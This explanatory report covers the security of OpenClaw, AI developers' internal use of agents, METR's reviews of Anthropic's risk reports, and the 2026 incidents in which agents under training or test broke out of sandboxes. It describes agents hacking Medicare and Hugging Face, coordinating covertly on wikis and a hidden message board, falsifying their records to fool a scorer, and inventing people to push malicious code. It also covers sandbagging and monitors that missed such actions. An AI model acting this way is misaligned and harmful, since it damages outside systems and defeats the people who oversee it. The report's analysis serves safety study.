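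The damage was trivial, but every condition for an accident was present. The agent could find the flaw, had a live account to use, and took a step that its owner didn't want and learned of only afterwards. If a surgical waiting list lacked the same check, the same behaviour could injure someone, even someone who had no agent. A forecaster who counts only the systems that owners deliberately connect to their agents will therefore underestimate what those agents can damage.

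### OpenClaw in late 2026

OpenClaw has outlasted the craze. By 26 August, about 388,000 people had starred it on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Stars measure interest rather than use, but Steinberger says companies run OpenClaw in production. Tencent, NVIDIA and Microsoft have helped secure it.

OpenClaw's code has had unusually close scrutiny. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 security reports, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, by its own count. In September, it announced the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The developers have fixed all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the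 project's announcement. One lesson from the audit for oversight is that when an owner withdraws an agent's access, the program has to apply the change to tasks already under way, or the agent can keep using that access.

Most of the trouble in February came from owners' settings and skills written by other people, and a good audit of the code doesn't settle those problems. Version 2.0, released in August, addresses one of them by refusing to complete a network installation that would leave OpenClaw open without a login (Pogorelec, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, 2026). But the sandbox, which confines untrusted code, is off by default, and the program stores passwords and keys unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register. Steinberger told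 GitHub that balancing convenience against safe defaults is hard, and users complained when the developers tightened restrictions.

ClawHub now shows security scan results beside each skill. But in one month, the team handled around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged, and in June Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that malicious skills were still getting through. In November, Perry (2026) still treated the program as a serious concern for companies in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*.

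Fixes also reach users slowly. After the PocketOS accident, Railway could protect all its customers by changing its own service. But OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines, and Claw Times noted in March that there was no central way to update or stop every installation. Each owner has to install the fix, and in February only a minority of the exposed installations were running the latest version.

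## How far ahead is AI developers' own use of agents?

OpenClaw's owners gave wide access to agents running on models that anyone could buy. AI developers also give their own agents wide access, but these agents can run on models that nobody outside the company has used, and they work on the code and data behind the next generation of models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own agents, including unreleased ones, inside the company.

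### Why developers come first

A developer's staff can start using a model once it is good enough to help them, while customers wait for safety tests and product work. On 15 July 2026, the cut-off date for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model was for internal use only. Anthropic called it Model 2 and judged it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, though weaker in some areas.

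Developers also get computing power more cheaply, because they pay roughly what the chips and electricity cost, while customers pay the list price for every hour an agent runs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies put something like 10,000 times as much computing power behind their own use of AI as ordinary users can. That number sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement, but it is hard to doubt that the companies can use more computing power than their customers.

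AI research suits agents too. It is mostly software work, so staff can often test an agent's output automatically and discard it if it fails. They also know the models' weaknesses better than most customers do.

Competition gives developers another reason to hurry. A company that automates part of its research can build its next model sooner, and its rivals then have to keep up. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that this pressure leads every leading company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counters that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. On either view, a leading developer has a strong incentive to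 use its best agents heavily and early.

### How far it has gone

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. But the share of code written by AI is a weak measure of autonomy, since an engineer may have specified and checked every line. Figures on who uses agents, and for how long, are more informative.

In *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, Constantin (2026) reports that 98% of OpenAI employees were using Codex agents by June, but stresses that OpenAI supplied all the data. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside the company. They also found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. Token counts don't measure research output,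 because an agent that tries ten bad approaches generates more tokens than one that finds the answer at once. But no person reads 50 times as much text as before, so staff must be reviewing a much smaller share of what their agents write.

Some of this work involves large teams of agents. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said that OpenAI sometimes has 100 agents contributing to one project over a weekend, according to 龙's Chinese-language article *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under a single researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Mathematics is an unusually safe place to try this because few other jobs have such a reliable way to check the work. A proof checker accepts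 or rejects each step, so the researcher didn't have to trust the agents or read everything they wrote.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that human interventions inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session in late 2025. Staff may still have spent as much time supervising. If they ran about 64% more sessions, they intervened just as often in total, with their attention spread over more work.

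In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This forecast depends on what Anthropic counts as leading. Agents are also likely to take over the easiest tasks first, so progress on the rest may be slower.

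Staff surveys are weaker evidence. Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each, and its poll for Mythos had 130. In its survey of technical workers, METR found that the answer depends heavily on the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate for the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording. People do extra tasks because AI has made them quick, and many of those tasks aren't worth much. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew the results of METR's 2025 experiment. METR wants AI companies to run the same survey internally and ask managers too.

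### Can agents choose the experiments?

Research involves writing code, but also deciding which experiment to run next and what its result means. In the Claude Code sessions described earlier, people still made about 70% of the planning decisions. If models became better than experts at planning experiments, developers would have good reason to hand planning over to them too.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as training a small language model or choosing the data to train it on. The model under test, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words to a second agent, the Coder, which wrote the program, ran it on one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reported the results. The Researcher then kept designing experiments until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. It could not write or run any experiment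 code itself, and the Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher could not do better by being a better programmer.

Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same Coder and the same budgets. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt.

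The main measure is how much less computing a model needs than the expert to get equally far:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours, at the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The two rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the worse of their final scores. Each model attempted each problem six times, and the overall figure is a geometric mean, which keeps one extreme result from dominating.

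Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 (0.76 to 3.81), so it may have been no better than the experts. Both models refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone barely changed their results.

The growth of the best models' multiplier is more startling than its level. It doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and about every three months after that (interval 1.7 to 5 months). However, the models' final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models have rapidly become quicker at matching what an expert can achieve, but have improved much more slowly at surpassing it.

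Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback, which probably makes the models look more capable than they are. They also supplied the problems, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can identify problems worth solving. But models would probably do better if they could spend as much money per run as the experts cost. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that small problems on one chip resemble research on a company's largest clusters.

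TasteVal tests ability, so it doesn't measure how many experiments agents already choose at AI companies. But a developer short of chips would need a strong reason not to let a model choose experiments if the model uses chips twice as efficiently as an expert.

### Is the research itself going faster?

The best evidence on this question comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that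 means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

The estimate is sensitive to method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis and falling to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so less clear-cut work may not have sped up as much. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

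The public can't check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern about revealing information that could help rival developers, but the redactions leave outsiders with a conclusion and only part of the reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

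Anthropic's own public statement also left out its central estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In August, the company said that AI had accelerated this work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with 1.97, but a reader would probably have imagined a lower figure.

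### Why internal use matters for timing

Someone who followed only released models could have missed the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone can be explained by a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and otherwise the old rate. That explanation no longer fits the data once the internal models are included. Public forecasters therefore tend to learn of a change in pace after it has happened. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

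Internal agents also work on the systems that produce later models. A subtle bug in a developer's training code or safety tests could affect a model that millions of people later use, whereas a bug introduced by a customer's agent usually harms that customer. The harm to later users might never be traced to the original bug. An agent that deliberately does poor work could cause the same problem. One of the dangers Anthropic assessed is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on purpose across many tasks, none of which looks alarming by itself.

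Anthropic therefore treats internal use as a serious risk in its own right. Its report claims that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with such harm from internal use. If so, loss of oversight could become a real risk inside an AI developer while surveys of ordinary businesses still show cautious users approving one command at a time.

### How long is the lead?

Developers rarely publish when their staff first used a model, so any estimate relies on a few cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. That gap is long by current standards and dates from before agents were useful. The Fermat proof suggests a shorter gap. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026 and described the work in a document about Fable 5.2, which it released to customers on 9 November. If the agents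 ran on an early version of that model, Anthropic was using it at least six weeks before its customers, plus the 11 days the work took.

A reasonable range for the time between internal use and release is one to seven months, with two or three months as a rough central guess. That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because "internal use" might mean five researchers or the whole company, the version that staff first try is not the one customers get, and some models are never released. Even a short lead in time can be a large lead in ability. If unreleased models are on TasteVal's recent trend, a one-month lead multiplies the efficiency of experiments by about 1.3, a three-month lead by 2, and a seven-month lead by 5. Anthropic judged Model 2 only slightly better than Mythos 5, which is a reason not to assume the larger figures.

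Delaying a model's release for safety can lengthen the developer's lead if its staff keep using the model in the meantime. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. Such a delay protects the public from misuse of the model, but it also means that fewer outsiders can test what the model does.

Outsiders also take time to use a released model as intensively as its developer does. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents using agents at work rose by 28 percentage points in about a year, to 59% in April 2026. At that pace it would reach OpenAI's 98% around September 2027, about 15 months after OpenAI did. Adoption usually slows as it nears 100%, so the lag may be longer. The comparison exaggerates how unusual OpenAI is, because a company that makes an agent will get its own staff to use it.

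The most adventurous outside users are much closer behind. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. AI developers are ahead of users like these mostly because they can use new agents before release, so what happens inside AI companies could reach these users within months and typical organisations a year or more later.

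### What METR accepted, and what it didn't

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of 15 July. In its previous report, in February, it had rated the risk "very low". Anthropic thought the evidence might still support that rating but chose the more cautious one.

METR's reviewers agreed with "low" as a best guess for the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 20 October 2026). They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods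 would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report and did not investigate Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

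The reasons behind their verdict matter more for timing than the verdict itself. A safety argument that relies on good safeguards can still hold when a stronger model arrives, at least if the safeguards improve too, but one that relies on the model's limits holds only until a model exceeds them. Suppose the models of July were a year short of a dangerous ability at the old pace of progress. If METR is right that the pace has doubled, they were only about six months short, and staff would use the more capable model before anyone else.

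METR's reviews of a separate section, on the risks of automated research, changed in a similar way. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The reviewer of the August version had much more access than Jurkovic and colleagues did.

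### The developers' reply

AI companies can fairly point out that the public knows about these weaknesses largely because developers agreed to publish. In October 2025, Anthropic released its first risk report as a trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The company found a very low but not negligible risk, and it published an internal review and one by METR alongside the report. The August 2026 report describes a review that models must go through before staff can use them widely, so checks no longer begin only after internal deployment. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, although a model's opinion of whether it is safe deserves little weight.

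Anthropic has also given evaluators more freedom. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

OpenAI has introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now requires a review when a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its second account of how agents affect its own research, covers internal agent use, code changes, experiments, and the cost of agents relative to staff. Its subtitle, *The jagged frontier*, refers to the agents' still uneven performance.

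Critics reply that companies still set their own rules. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Mowshowitz lists, objected that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. His defense has some merit, since a rule written for last year's models might forbid a harmless use and miss a dangerous one. But flexibility also lets a company relax its standards when a rival is catching up.

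Cotra (2026) raises a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Even a well-organised safety case may rest on judgement that outsiders can't test. Cotra works at METR, and Benton was about to join it, so their criticisms and METR's reviews are less independent of each other than they may seem.

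### Does expert supervision make internal use safer?

Ordinary accidents with agents probably do less harm at AI companies than elsewhere. The companies' engineers know how agents tend to fail, and most can restore a deleted file. They can also withdraw a bad model from everyone at once, which nobody can do for OpenClaw. An agent that wipes a test database at Anthropic is likely to do less harm than one that makes the same mistake at a small firm like PocketOS.

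But expertise helps only when an expert reviews the work, and as internal use grows, people review a smaller share of it. OpenAI now requires an automated security check on every code change and blocks those that fail. Sottiaux thinks the checking models are better at this than people. Even if that's right, the experts are relying on one model to catch another's mistakes. Skilled people also may not supervise closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than others did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the August report covers a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

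Experts also have a harder task than customers, because they supervise each model when people know least about it. By the time customers get it, the developer has usually found and fixed some of its faults. The stakes are higher in internal use too. Even if expert supervision made a serious failure ten times less likely per session, an internal session would still carry more expected harm than a public one whenever an internal failure did more than ten times the damage. It is easy to imagine that much damage from an agent that can alter the next model's training, and this fits Anthropic's judgement that catastrophe is more likely to begin with internal use.

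Nor did expertise prevent the incidents of summer 2026, when agents under training or test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems outside those companies.

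## What happened when agents under training or test reached outside systems in 2026?

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside systems during training or testing. In training, a model attempts many tasks and an automatic scorer rewards its successes. In testing, staff give it hard problems to find out what it can do. Developers run enormous numbers of agents in these ways before customers see them, normally in a sandbox that limits what the agents can reach. Some of the agents that entered outside systems broke out of a sandbox, while others used an internet connection that somebody had left open. The earliest break-in known so far happened in January 2026, and nobody noticed it until August.

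### Data collection that turned into hacking

In the spring, OpenAI ran agents on timed web-research tasks. OpenAI intended them to read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The agents discovered that some old wikis, websites that anyone can edit, accepted their messages, and they began leaving each other answers there to finish in time.

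The timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) starts with test edits on 11 May. On 24 May, agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up the posts. The agents returned on 16 June, made about 13,000 edits in a week, and saved backup copies when they saw pages disappearing. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief reappearance in July.

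It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Its employees started visiting the wiki after the agents had stopped, according to SiliconANGLE. Unnamed insiders told Reuters, quoted by Willison, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the story broke and had kept it quiet. They also said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but that doesn't address the insiders' other claims. The public learned of the messages on 4 September from independent researchers who were looking for traces of agents online.

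The harm to DseWiki was mostly clutter and a moderator's lost time, but agents on similar tasks also tried to hack websites. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. The report, published by the research organisation Transluce on 23 September, describes attempts against the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25–26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June. The agents were looking for ordinary data and turned to hacking after normal requests failed.

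None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, although the records are incomplete. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents on the wiki, but could not directly link the New Mexico one. They also found agents working around access limits as early as 6 March, when one was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. They found weaker evidence of similar activity from November 2025. A week after reporting this, Cable, Chiu and colleagues described two further attempts in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. Both were crude and failed, and the researchers found no case in those records of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public.

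Another researcher found that agents had collected access keys that people had accidentally exposed online, and had used them to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site, according to Fortune (2026).

### The Medicare intrusion

One attempt succeeded. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent got in and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of the service's internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

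OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said nobody believed it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

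OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff read it the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

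OpenAI said it had waited to share its findings because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which puts the number of Australian government systems reached at four. The company apologised on 29 September.

### Hugging Face

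The largest incident began with a hacking test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in July without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the public internet. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used those credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to take over part of its infrastructure. They ran code on its live dataset service, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained extensive control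 of OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used a hidden message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated from one another.

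Its staff had seen several warnings:

- On 8 May, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed, and tried to break through the same package service.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around then, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to stop.
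- On 4 July, agents overloaded the service until it crashed. Staff found that they had created an administrator-level account, took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about.

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

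Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It told the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. An alert on OpenAI's systems on 19 July led its staff to link the alert to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed the link publicly on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but it found another copy in use on 29 July.

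### The British test

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test that went wrong for different reasons. From 25 to 28 July, it ran 122 trials in which it gave one of seven models a simulated network to break into. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people and outside systems alone.

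AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressed a maintainer to approve it. When somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages for other agents, and some of those agents later found and reused its accounts.

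SC Media reports that one person who questioned the code, Demir, didn't realise that the accounts arguing back belonged to an agent, and began to doubt the objection. Demir then ran the code in isolation and confirmed that it was malicious, and a project developer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

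AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The team found the traffic through general network monitoring, since nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. The institute published its account on 4 August.

### What Anthropic found when it looked back

OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and found three incidents the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built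 the exercises had left them connected. The usual safeguards against hacking were also off.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic reported that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

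Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, to get into that company's database. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

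The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the companies on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. But its first search had missed some records, and in August it found the January case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

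Meta and Google had cases too. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed one. In September, the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Since four leading developers were affected, carelessness at a single company can't fully explain the cases.

### How long it took to notice

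| Case | Began | First noticed by | Those running the agents knew | Those affected heard from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's January case | January | Anthropic | about seven months later | by September |
| Anthropic's other three | April onwards | Anthropic | up to about three months later | three days after that, where reachable |
| Messages on DseWiki | 24 May | a moderator, after nine days | disputed | not known |
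| Medicare | 18 June | OpenAI | within 55 days | after 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, within five days | after nine days | the same day |
| AISI's test | 25 July | AISI | after three days | within ten days |

The delays were short when somebody was monitoring a network while the agents were active, and long when the cases were found later by searching old records. Hugging Face prompted those searches by catching an intruder. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, and Anthropic then looked for similar cases. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the three companies in Anthropic's first report might still not know about the intrusions into their own systems.

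Notice could also come long after discovery. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that, after the wiki story broke, OpenAI told Reuters its review had found no other activity matching the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale. OpenAI's security team had already documented the Medicare intrusion. The statement may have been accurate, since the Medicare case was much smaller, but few readers would have guessed that it was consistent with a break-in at a government health service.

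The public first heard of such a case in July, but Anthropic's search of its transcripts moved the first known break-in back to January. The first public report is therefore a poor guide to when the risk began. A company that kept fewer transcripts, or searched them less thoroughly, could have had earlier cases that nobody will ever find.

### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't be exploited. These agents then looked for a general way to fool the scorer. They seem to have targeted Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In its own account, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the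 agents' hope of finding solutions there.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out the answers to all their tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer the wrong way. OpenAI had apparently never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

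Because of the same mistaken belief, the agents researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained at least one small, successful falsification. Many agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. These findings are limited because the investigators had only six days, had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts, and did not check OpenAI's own report.

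Impossible tasks explain only some of the misbehavior. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the task's limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Training also contributed. An internal OpenAI model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told PBS that developers train models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking.

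In July, Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that nothing around them was real. In September, it revised that view, concluding that the models had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also regretted relying so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

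The revision rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly less likely to attack. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

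Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. The research model kept going in most reruns, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, now looks partly like luck.

Anthropic could fix a bad connection by sealing the sandbox, but that would not fix the model's recklessness, which could show up wherever the model works. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. OpenAI's research agents are a reason to doubt this, because nobody had told them to attack anything either. However, they were another company's models and may have had different faults.

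### Would the same thing happen in a product?

Both developers emphasise that the models they offer customers have safeguards that were absent here. OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards used in its products, which OpenAI says would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly notes that Anthropic's and AISI's tests deliberately ran without cyber safeguards.

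Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of its first three cases, and the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. But monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's actions because, based on that reasoning, they too classified the environment as simulated. In a reconstruction of one of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

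These are good reasons to expect fewer such incidents among customers. They are less reassuring for the people whose systems the agents entered. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's classifiers were on, and developers will keep turning safeguards off for some tests because they can't otherwise measure what a model can do. Some of the incidents also happened during training on routine tasks, where an agent can reach the wrong website without any filter being switched off. A 30% rate is still far too high to rely on if the sandbox fails again.

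### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI first cut its research agents' network access and removed the package service they had exploited. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, Axios reported. Then another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

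OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

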